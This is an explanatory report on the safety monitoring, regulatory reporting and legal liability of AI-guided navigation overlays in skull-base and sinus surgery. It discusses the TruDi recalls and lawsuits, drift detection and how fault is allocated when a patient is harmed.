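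Errors of position need a different check, in which the surgeon touches a bony landmark with a tracked instrument and sees whether the navigation screen shows the tip there. In September 2023 the American company Acclarent recalled TruDi, a navigation system for sinus and skull base surgery, when used with one type of curette, a scraping tool. The screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). A surgeon who checked the system with another instrument might have found nothing wrong, so it makes sense to repeat the check with every tracked instrument that will go near an artery.

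An overlay on live video has no tracked tip to test. The nearest equivalent is to point at a landmark the surgeon is sure of, such as the midline, and check whether the outline is in the right place relative to that landmark. This would catch an outline that has shifted well to one side, but probably not one that is 2 mm too wide.

Software can also test whether the picture is one it has any business interpreting. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, *f*. During development, the team records the average of those lists over the training frames, *μ*, and a table of how the numbers vary together, *Σ*. The distance of a new frame from the training frames is then

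*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Real networks use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose redness averages 40 in the training frames and typically varies by 5, while brightness averages 60 and typically varies by 10, and the two vary independently. A frame with redness 45 and brightness 65 gives *d*² = 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so *d* is 1.1. A bloody frame with redness 60 and brightness 40 gives *d*² = 4² + 2² = 20, so *d* is 4.5. If the software treats anything above 3 as unfamiliar, it will warn about the bloody frame.

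It will also warn about roughly 1% of ordinary frames, or 16 per minute of video, if the numbers follow a bell curve, so the software should wait for a run of unfamiliar frames before reacting. The larger problem is that an unfamiliar picture isn't necessarily one the software gets wrong. A new camera with a different colour balance might trigger the warning all day without doing any harm. The warning might also miss a patient whose carotid runs unusually close to the midline, because the bone in front of it looks ordinary.

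### Hiding a doubtful outline

The software can hide an outline when its confidence is low. Suppose the outline is wrong in 50 of 1,000 operations, and the software hides 30 of the wrong outlines and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Surgeons then see 875 outlines, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among displayed outlines falls from 5% to 2.3%.

Whether the filter protects patients depends on how surgeons respond to the wrong outlines it still shows. In an invented example, surgeons who see all 50 wrong outlines follow one in ten, or 5. If the filter removes 30 but makes surgeons more trusting, so that they follow three in ten of the remaining 20, they follow 6. The surgery is then slightly more dangerous, even though the software is more accurate. The wrong outlines that pass such a filter are by definition the ones with high confidence, so a simulation should test how surgeons treat them.

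The London confidence label would also make a poor filter by itself, since it can stay high when the network has missed an artery.

When the software hides a structure's outline, the display should state that guidance for that structure is unavailable, so that nobody mistakes the blank area for a safe one. The software should also use two confidence limits, for example hiding the outline when confidence falls below 75% and restoring it only after confidence has stayed above 85% for two seconds. With a single limit, the outline would blink on and off whenever confidence hovered around that limit, when the surgeon most needs to concentrate.

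### Going back to surgery without the overlay

Surgical teams need a practised plan for losing the overlay. One person says aloud that guidance is off. The surgeon stops advancing, looks at the main screen and finds the midline and both carotid ridges again. The team has kept the Doppler probe and navigation ready throughout. Someone other than the surgeon deals with the computer, and the team checks the overlay against a landmark before turning it back on during that operation.

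The London set-up makes the first part easy because the surgeon's main picture does not depend on the software. However, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery* reports that both London failures happened before surgery began, so they do not show how a team would cope if the overlay failed while the surgeon was drilling. A hospital could rehearse this on a simulator and measure how long the surgeon takes to point correctly to both arteries after the overlay disappears.

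### Finding silent failures in the recordings

Teams will find most silent failures afterwards, if at all. To do so, they need the video as the surgeon saw it and a log of what the software was doing. The log should include the software version, each outline with its confidence and the age of the video frame used to draw it, every warning, and every press of the pedal.

The log and the video must be synchronized. If the log runs two seconds ahead of a video recorded at 24 frames a second, a reviewer will look 48 frames away from the outline that caused the problem and may wrongly clear or blame the software. A simple remedy is to record the same visible event in both, such as a flash on the screen when the software starts.

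A reviewer who knows that the patient bled will find a bad outline more easily than one who doesn't, so reviewers should not be told the outcome. They should also mark the arteries on the plain video before seeing what the software drew. The London reviewers used blinded recordings from the endoscope and of the wider operating theatre, which suited their questions about technique and distraction. To look for silent failures, a hospital would also have to compare the reviewers' outlines with the software's.

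The hospital would also have to review operations in which nothing seemed to go wrong. If, in 2% of operations, the outline covers an artery and nobody notices, the chance that a random sample of 30 recordings contains no such case is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the hospital would need to review about 150 recordings, which is most of a year's pituitary surgery in London. Reviewers can shorten the search by starting with recordings in which the log has a long run of unfamiliar frames or an outline that jumped, but they should still take some at random because the log will look unremarkable in the worst cases.

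### Noticing that the outlines have got worse

Software can start to perform worse without anyone changing it, for example when the hospital buys a new endoscope, a new surgeon arrives or the patients' cases become more complicated. Engineers call this drift. A software update can also cause a sudden decline in performance.

Counting how often surgeons reject the outline is a cheap way to watch for either. A surgeon who states a plan before pressing the pedal, as suggested earlier, gives the hospital something to count. Suppose surgeons normally reject the outline in 10% of operations, and after an update they reject it in 6 of the next 20. If nothing had changed, the chance of six or more rejections would be

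*P* = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to 20

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* operations out of 20. The answer is about 1.1%. That is reason enough to hide the overlay and look at the six recordings.

Six rejections in 20 operations don't prove that the update is faulty. If 50 hospitals each used that threshold to check a harmless update, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold also often misses real increases. If the update doubled the true rejection rate to 20%, a hospital would have only about a 20% chance of reaching six rejections in 20 operations. Even if the rate tripled, the chance would be only 58%. Hospitals that pooled their counts would notice an increase sooner.

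The number of rejections also depends as much on the surgeons as on the software. Trainees change their minds more readily than specialists, so the count could fall in a month with more trainees. A falling count might mean that the outlines are better or that surgeons are being less careful, and only the random reviews can show which. Most importantly, the count leaves out wrong outlines that surgeons accepted.

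### Who has to report, and how fast

Manufacturers bear most of the legal duty for software on the market. The table lists the main deadlines in the American rule known as Part 803, Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the British rules on monitoring devices after sale, which took effect in June 2025. The deadlines run from when the company or hospital becomes aware of the event.

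| Place | Who reports | What, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause one if repeated, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| United States | Hospital | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
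| European Union | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, to the national authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The same as in the EU |

Individual surgeons can report failures directly to the regulator through MedWatch in the United States and Yellow Card in Britain. Practice in the EU varies by country. A research system in a trial, like the one in London, comes under that trial's reporting rules.

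If an AI-drawn outline strays onto a carotid artery and the surgeon notices in time, the manufacturer would probably have to report it in the EU and Britain, where a serious incident includes a malfunction that might have led to serious harm. An American manufacturer would also have to report it if a repeat would be likely to injure someone. But an American hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer may never learn of it. Regulators therefore rely largely on voluntary reports to learn of near misses that would reveal a silent failure before it injures a patient.

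European law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. A jump in rejected outlines might qualify, but manufacturers can report it only if hospitals send them the counts.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is the best-known example of a surgical navigation system for which reports of problems increased after a company added AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* brought it to wide attention in February 2026. Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, after the system had been on sale for about three years. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events between the change and November 2025.

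At least ten people were injured in the later period, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

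Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any injury. The first claim is correct. An adverse event report is a notice that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while it was in use, and the FDA warns that such reports can't establish blame. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because the reports can't rule out a causal connection either.

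The increase looks dramatic. Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in just over four years is about 24 a year, roughly nine times as many. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. But the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

If surgeons used TruDi in three times as many operations and became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. Neither the number of operations nor the reporting rate is public. Use of a new product usually grows, and doctors may report more problems once they hear of others' complaints. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same event.

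Even the later rate is unknown, because the number of operations is unknown. The 2023 recall covered 141 units. If those were all the systems in use and each did 20 operations a year, 24 reports would mean one for every 118 operations. At 200 operations a year each, it would be one for every 1,175. The first rate would be alarming for sinus surgery, while at the second the reports could be mostly of minor faults. Counting only injuries doesn't solve the problem. They rose similarly, from one in three years to at least ten in four years, but a rate would still require the number of operations.

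The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) covers one of the two strokes, the one that followed an operation in June 2022. Its editors created the entry in March 2026 and list the Reuters article as the only report, though they took the exact date of the operation from a court filing. Treating the entry and the article as separate evidence would count the same allegation twice.

### What the AI in TruDi did

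Most of the injury reports are about the position of an instrument, which AI doesn't appear to have computed. TruDi's manufacturer, Biosense Webster, described how the system works in a summary it submitted for the FDA's July 2023 clearance of the third version. Innolitics has republished the summary. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The system calculates the tip's position from that current and shows it on a scan that the team has matched to the patient's face. The company calls this the main feature and lists it as unchanged from the second version, which the FDA cleared in January 2020, before Acclarent announced any AI.

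Acclarent (2021) announced two features that used machine learning. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a CT scan taken before surgery, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath calculates the shortest route to a target without crossing bone. The software enhancements listed in the 2023 clearance summary include manual editing of the labelled structures and a three-dimensional view of the path, but the summary doesn't mention machine learning.

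So tracking could have failed even while the AI worked correctly. Suppose TruSeg has labelled a structure correctly and the system is set to warn when an instrument comes within 3 mm of it. If the tracking shows the tip 4 mm further away than it is, the screen will still show a 4 mm gap when the instrument touches the structure, and no warning will sound. A poor match between scan and face would have the same effect. Acclarent's announcement warned that inaccurate navigation could cause unintended injury to the eye sockets or nervous system, a danger that existed before the AI was added.

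The recall of September 2023 is the clearest evidence that ordinary software can cause this kind of fault. The FDA attributed the curette's wrong position to a "software design change" and listed a fluid leak, impaired vision and damage to the skull base among the possible results. Its record does not mention AI. In tests before the 2020 clearance, the second version had an average error of 1.1 mm in simulated use, according to Innolitics, but a later update to that version gave the wrong position for the curette. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the software until they had installed a corrected version. The fault can't be assumed to have caused the strokes, though, because both followed operations that widen a sinus with a balloon, and Reuters does not mention a curette in either.

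This does not rule out the AI as a cause. A structure that TruSeg missed would set off no warning, and a surgeon might have followed a TruPath route that ran too close to an artery. Adding the AI could have introduced a fault elsewhere in the program. Surgeons might also have relied on the system more once the company advertised it as intelligent. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the scan, software version and tracking log from each operation, and could then replay the operation with the AI features on and off. The public reports don't contain this information.

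### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the company has investigated and found something to correct. In a software recall, the company usually sends a warning letter and a patch, so users may not have to return the device.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared against its recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. Of all the recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

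Recalls appear concentrated soon after clearance partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared a year ago can only have had an early recall. But Lee and colleagues also accounted for device age by estimating how many devices get through each period without a recall. About 3.4% had a recall in the first year. The rate then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Early recalls therefore seem to be a real pattern, and a hospital has good reason to watch a new system most closely in its first year.

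Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This suggests that testing on patients' data catches faults, although companies that skip such tests may be less careful in other ways. The study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it missed faults fixed by those updates.

The study covers all of medicine and does not separate faults in the AI from faults in the rest of the device. The September 2025 recall of Surgical Theater's augmented-reality software for spine surgery is closer to brain guidance. The software lays several scans over one another. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Surgical Theater* (2025), the upper layers could become misaligned with the main one when a user entered a large rotation. This is a typical silent failure, since each layer looks normal by itself. The company let customers keep using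 the software if they checked the alignment in a separate 3D view, and promised a patch within about ten days. The recall record does not mention AI and lists the cause as under investigation.

Similar faults have occurred in brain surgery. In earlier FDA recalls, Medtronic corrected navigation software that could show the wrong depth during a brain biopsy, and Zimmer Biomet corrected software that could send the arm of its ROSA Brain robot to the wrong position. In all these cases, the danger was that the system could show or move to the wrong position while otherwise seeming to work, which is also the main danger of an overlay.

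The recall records also have gaps. The Surgical Theater entry gives the quantity as three units but lists customers in 12 states, Washington, D.C., and four other countries, so the quantity doesn't show how many surgeons had the software. The FDA also filed the recall under a product class for light-based treatment of COVID-19, apparently by mistake, so anyone searching by class for faults in navigation software would miss it.

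### Reports too thin to judge

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Of these, 115 (about 8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports could still involve AI errors, because a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place reports a wrong position and has no way of knowing which part of the program produced it.

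Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to decide. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the reports, a range too wide to show whether an update had made things better or worse.

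Many faults also never appear in the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's report database and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They counted 43 recalled devices, fewer than Lee and colleagues did, partly because their cut-off date was earlier. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a report nor a notice. Some reports or notices may have been filed under a different product name, but a regulator relying on these sources alone could have missed half of the recalled devices.

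Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. Navigation systems belong to the first group and have more parts that can fail. Recalled devices were most often linked to use problems, meaning that people had not used the product as the manufacturer expected. Investigators may disagree about what belongs in this category. If a surgeon takes "Sella: 92%" to mean that it is safe to cut, one investigator might call it a user's mistake and another a badly designed label.

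The manufacturer usually makes that judgment, since it holds the data. Reuters describes 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that the device had missed only one, which may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. The company attributed some of the other reports to the way data appeared on the screen and declined to explain every case fully.

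### What a useful report would contain

A report on a guidance system failure should let someone who was not in the room work out which part failed. Most of the information needed is already available in the operating theatre or on the computer at the time.

| Field | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Software version and date of the last update | Whether the fault began with a change |
| Functions switched on at the time | Whether the AI was running at all |
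| Instrument in use, and the last landmark check made with it | Whether the tracking was already wrong |
| The outline, position, confidence and warnings on the screen | What the surgeon was told |
| The true position, and how the team established it | How large the error was, in millimetres |
| The surgeon's plan before and after looking | Whether the output changed the operation |
| What the Doppler probe or other checks found | Whether another safeguard worked |
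| Injury, near miss or no effect | How serious the event was |
| Result of replaying the recording with the AI on and off | Whether the AI caused the error |
| A shared number for all reports of the same event | Whether two reports describe one patient |
| Operations done with that version so far | How often the problem occurs |

A hospital can fill in most of these within a day or two if it keeps synchronised recordings. The replay will normally need the manufacturer's help, and an outside expert should be able to repeat it. The hospital should save the log before anyone restarts or updates the computer, since either may erase it.

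The last field would have made the most difference to the TruDi case. A hospital knows only its own total, so the manufacturer should publish the number of operations and reports for each version every few months. If Acclarent had done this from 2018, anyone could have checked whether reports per operation rose after it added the AI.

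## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

To get compensation in most countries, an injured patient must prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective, and that this caused the injury. An adverse event report records much less than this. If the surgeon was using guidance software, the surgeon and the software's maker can each blame the other.

### The rules a claim depends on

Patients who sue surgeons usually claim negligence, which means showing that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that the injury would not have happened otherwise. In the United States, the standard is broadly what a reasonably careful surgeon in the same field would have done, and each side calls experts to say what that is. English courts follow *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have supported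 the decision. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this supporting opinion must have a logical basis. A torn carotid artery doesn't prove negligence under either standard, since careful surgeons occasionally tear one.

Hospitals are liable for the negligence of their employees. This includes surgeons in Britain's National Health Service, but not the many American surgeons who work as independent contractors. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance if it skips training or keeps using software after a recall.

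A patient who sues the maker, however, may not have to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the patient has to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Texas also requires anyone who alleges a design defect to show that a safer design was feasible. For an overlay, a safer design might hide the outline of the sella whenever the software can't detect both arteries.

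Proving a defect in a neural network is hard because some wrong outputs are expected. If a maker promised no more than 1 dangerous outline in 200 operations and kept to that rate, a patient harmed by such an outline was harmed by software working as specified. The patient would have to argue that the promised rate was too high, that the error was avoidable, or that nobody told the surgeon about the risk.

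The last argument depends on the learned intermediary rule in American law, under which the maker of a medical device generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. A patient who sues must show that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have changed what the doctor did, so the doctor's testimony can decide the case.

A recent trial over a hernia mesh shows how such a claim can succeed. Levin Papantonio (2026), the law firm that represented the patient, reports that the mesh's protective coating dissolved in about seven days, although its maker, Covidien, had told doctors to expect 30. The mesh stuck to the patient's bowel. His surgeon's testimony supported the claim. Covidien blamed the patient's medical history, but the jury awarded him and his wife $88 million. The judge then said she would reduce the award, which she said appeared to be "the product of passion",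 according to Law360's *Judge Will Reduce 'Shocking' $88M Mesh Bellwether Verdict*. A maker of guidance software could face a similar claim if it told surgeons that its outlines were accurate to within 1 mm when they were often 3 mm off.

In the United States, a device maker's liability also depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval, unless the maker broke the FDA's requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an earlier one. TruDi and Stealth AXiS were cleared rather than approved, so their makers have less protection from lawsuits. This makes some sense, because clearance usually requires less evidence of safety.

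### One torn artery, four cases

Suppose a surgeon tears a carotid artery while opening the front wall of the sella, and the patient has a stroke. The software's outline of the safe area to open was either correct or incorrect, and the surgeon either followed it or did not.

| Case | Against the surgeon | Against the hospital | Against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | Careless technique | Responsibility for the surgeon, or poor staffing or equipment | Little to claim |
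| Followed wrong advice | A careful surgeon would have noticed or checked | Poor training, or a known fault left in use | A defect or poor warning that led the surgeon to the artery |
| Overrode right advice | No good reason to reject it, or no check afterwards | Poor training, or pressure to skip checks | False alarms or a confusing display led the surgeon to ignore it |
| Overrode wrong advice | The surgeon's own choice was careless | Responsibility for the surgeon | Usually fails, because the surgeon did not act on the error |

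**The surgeon follows correct advice.** The outline avoided the artery, but the drill slipped or a bone fragment cut the vessel wall. This is an ordinary surgical injury, so the patient has to show that the surgeon's technique was poor. A correct outline helps the surgeon show that the entry point was reasonable, but it does not excuse careless drilling. If nobody was careless, the patient may receive no compensation, even if the injury caused a severe stroke.

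**If the surgeon follows wrong advice**, the patient may have a claim against all three. Experts would ask whether the bony landmarks contradicted the outline and whether the surgeon used the Doppler probe. A surgeon who skipped this routine check because the software showed "safe" would have a weak defense. The maker would probably argue that its product only advised the surgeon, but that argument is less convincing if the maker advertised the product as a way to avoid arteries.

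The patient must also show that the outline made a difference. If recordings can't settle this, experts might compare risks. Let *a* be the chance of opening over the artery without guidance and *w* the chance with a wrong outline, as in the simulator tests. If everyone who would have been injured anyway is still injured, then for a patient who has been hurt

chance that the outline caused it = (*w* − *a*) / *w*

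If *a* is 4% and *w* is 30%, the result is 87%. If *w* is 6%, the result is 33%, and the patient could not show that the outline was more likely than not to blame, even though it raised the risk by half. The result exceeds 50% only when the wrong outline more than doubles the risk. The Texas Supreme Court used a similar threshold for population studies in a drug case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997).

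There is much better evidence of whether the overlay contributed to an injury if the surgeon says where they would open before looking at it. If the recording shows that the surgeon chose a safe point and then moved it towards the artery after seeing the overlay, nobody needs to estimate the cause from averages.

**The surgeon overrides correct advice.** The patient can cite as evidence that the screen showed the danger. A surgeon would not normally be negligent just for rejecting advice from an overlay tested in only six patients, but failing to check with the Doppler after a warning would be harder to defend. The maker could still face a claim if surgeons had learned to ignore the system because of its false alarms. But when dangerous entry points are rare, even good software can give mostly false warnings, so the patient would also need to show that a better design was possible.

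**The surgeon overrides wrong advice.** The surgeon was right to reject the bad outline but then chose another bad entry point. A court would judge that choice much as if no software had been used. The wrong outline is still a defect, but it creates no liability unless the patient can show that it caused harm some other way, perhaps by distracting the surgeon during bleeding.

In a real dispute, the parties often disagree about which outline was right, although it is given in these cases. A patient who can't obtain the log may not know which case applies.

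### The TruDi lawsuits

The two patients who sued over TruDi after having strokes had the same surgeon, Marc Dean. Reuters reports that he was using the system in sinus operations on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that an injury to her carotid artery led to a blood clot. Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation, spraying blood onto a company representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke the same day. Ralph sued in a state court in Dallas County, and Fernihough in the federal court in Fort Worth.

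Both suits allege that AI contributed to the injuries. Fernihough's also claims that Acclarent's president at the time wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market. According to the complaint, the company set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new features.

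How serious that allegation is depends on what the 80% measured, which the published account does not say. If the system put an instrument in the right place only four times out of five, it would be useless near an artery. If the figure was an overlap score for labelling structures on a scan, it could be fairly ordinary. In the London still-image study, trainees' outlines of the sella scored 80.2% against those of consultants. If it was such a score, Fernihough's lawyers would need to show which structures the software got wrong and whether one of those errors affected her operation.

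Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Under Texas law, a company that only sold a product is generally not liable for its defects, but there are exceptions if it took part in the design or knew of the defect when it supplied the product. These exceptions may be why the claims about the president's plans and Dean's warning matter so much. TruDi's FDA filing lists Biosense Webster as the manufacturer, which supports Acclarent's account of who made the system but doesn't settle who decided to add AI.

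Dean's alleged warning could also weaken the patients' case. It suggests that Acclarent knew of a problem, but if the surgeon already knew of it, the company can argue that warning him would have changed nothing. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi, so either side might question his independence as a witness. His lawyer declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

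Ralph had trouble getting evidence. On 15 August 2023, she asked a Texas court to let her question Acclarent before suing, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*. She wanted to know whether her injury came from the surgeon's negligence, an error by the company monitoring her nerves during surgery, or a defect in the navigation system. The monitoring company's representative had testified that everything seemed to be working properly. Her lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

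The trial judge agreed to her request, but an appeals court in Fort Worth reversed the order on 7 June 2024. The court found that she had not explained why the benefit of questioning the company before a suit outweighed the burden (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). Her lawyer had already cited a recall and complaints from surgeons, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement identifying the AI's supplier. The ruling came two weeks before the date she gave as her deadline to sue.

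The court was applying a rule meant to stop people from searching a company's files before making a claim. But Ralph had to decide whether to bring an expensive product case without knowing whether the product had failed. She also feared that federal law would block her claim, though that fear may have been exaggerated, given the Supreme Court's ruling on cleared devices.

Arguments over evidence have since moved into the lawsuits themselves. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to settle a dispute about disclosure without the court's help. The notice doesn't name the parties, but the description fits Fernihough's case.

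In the most recent reported ruling, on 21 September 2026, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals refused a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The court sits in Dallas, so this was probably Ralph's case. The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not find that TruDi was defective or had injured anyone. No ruling on the cause of either stroke has been reported.

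### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

If an American malpractice case reaches trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four short stories about a doctor choosing a treatment. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every story. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected its advice.

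So jurors may not automatically punish doctors for following an AI's advice. However, the experiment classified advice by whether it was standard, not by whether it was correct. An outline of the sella might follow standard practice and still cover an artery in a patient with distorted anatomy.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to that of a surgeon who overrides correct advice. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan. When the story included no AI, about 56% sided with the patient. That share rose to about 73% if the AI had found the bleed, a much larger change than the drop to 50% if the AI had missed it too.

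The same could happen with a recording of a surgeon drilling outside a correct outline. Jurors would see the one warning that proved right and none of the false alarms in other operations, so the defence should be allowed to tell them how often the software was wrong. Neither experiment included opposing experts, a judge's instructions or a group discussion, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real juries would decide. They also have limited relevance in England, where judges decide nearly all medical negligence cases without a jury.

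### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. A major update could bring an older system under the new rules, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

The new directive explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product, however the manufacturer supplies it. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects even if no one proves they were careless, and a company that sells a product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. This would make a defence like Acclarent's harder to use. A hospital that builds guidance software for its own use could also count as a manufacturer.

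Patients still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a patient has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

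Another presumption, which seems written with AI in mind, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the maker can then try to disprove it. How much this helps patients will depend on what judges accept as "likely". A log showing the outline over the artery should be enough to suggest a defect, but a stroke after an operation that used AI should not be enough on its own.

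The directive makes the biggest difference when a surgeon follows wrong advice. A maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the surgeon was careless too, though it can seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital afterwards. It also can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, if it controlled that update. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence under the 1985 directive, while most other member states allowed it.

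Ralph might not have done much better under these rules. They provide disclosure to people who are already claiming compensation in court, and American courts generally allow wide disclosure at that stage anyway.

Claims against surgeons and hospitals still depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In Germany, the civil code presumes an error when a patient is harmed by a risk that the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this idea to faulty equipment. It is doubtful that they would say a hospital fully controls a neural network. French public hospitals are already liable without fault for harm caused by defective products they use in treatment.

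### Britain's position

Britain has left the EU, so it does not have to adopt the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the 1985 rules, makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but defines a product as goods or electricity. Software built into a navigation machine would probably count as part of the goods. An overlay that a hospital downloads onto its own computer might not count as goods, and the patient would then have to prove negligence.

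Proving a defect could also be difficult. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the High Court rejected claims over metal hip joints after comparing their early failure rate with that of other hips. A patient injured during surgery with an overlay might have to show that the system made the surgery more dangerous than operating without it. By the earlier calculations, it could take thousands of operations to count enough injuries to establish that.

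In 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability that includes software and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act, most patients harmed in an NHS operation will find it simpler to sue the hospital trust for negligence. The trust is legally responsible for its surgeons, and a national scheme pays the damages.

### Who ought to pay

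The simplest proposal is to keep the surgeon liable for everything. The surgeon can feel the bone, use the Doppler and stop, and already has cover through insurance or an employer. Liability also gives the surgeon a strong reason to check the AI's guidance. But the surgeon can't inspect the network or know that an update has moved the carotid outline. Asharq Al-Awsat argues that supervision is meaningful only if doctors understand a tool's limits and have the time and authority to reject its advice. When they don't, making them pay damages protects the company that could have fixed the fault.

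Strict liability puts that cost on the maker, which can improve the software and spread the expense over all its customers. But it is hard to decide which injuries the maker should pay for. Suppose surgeons tear a carotid in 0.3% of operations and each injury costs £2 million to compensate. A maker that paid for every such injury while its overlay was in use would need about £6,000 per operation. If wrong outlines caused only one in 20 of the injuries, paying for those alone would cost £300 per operation. Paying for every injury might drive a useful product off the market, while paying only for those caused by wrong outlines requires the investigation that patients find so hard to get.

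Making the hospital liable gives the patient one organisation to sue. Hospitals choose the software, train the staff and keep the recordings. They could pay the patient and then recover money from the maker if the software was at fault. But a small hospital may not be able to judge a neural network before buying it, and might avoid even good systems if it had to pay first when they failed.

Contracts can divide that cost in advance. A hospital could require the maker to pay for injuries caused by software errors, keep old versions of the software available for replay and help investigate. But a large maker may have enough bargaining power to push most of the risk back onto the hospital. The patient has no part in the negotiation, so the contract should decide only who reimburses whom. EU law already stops makers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

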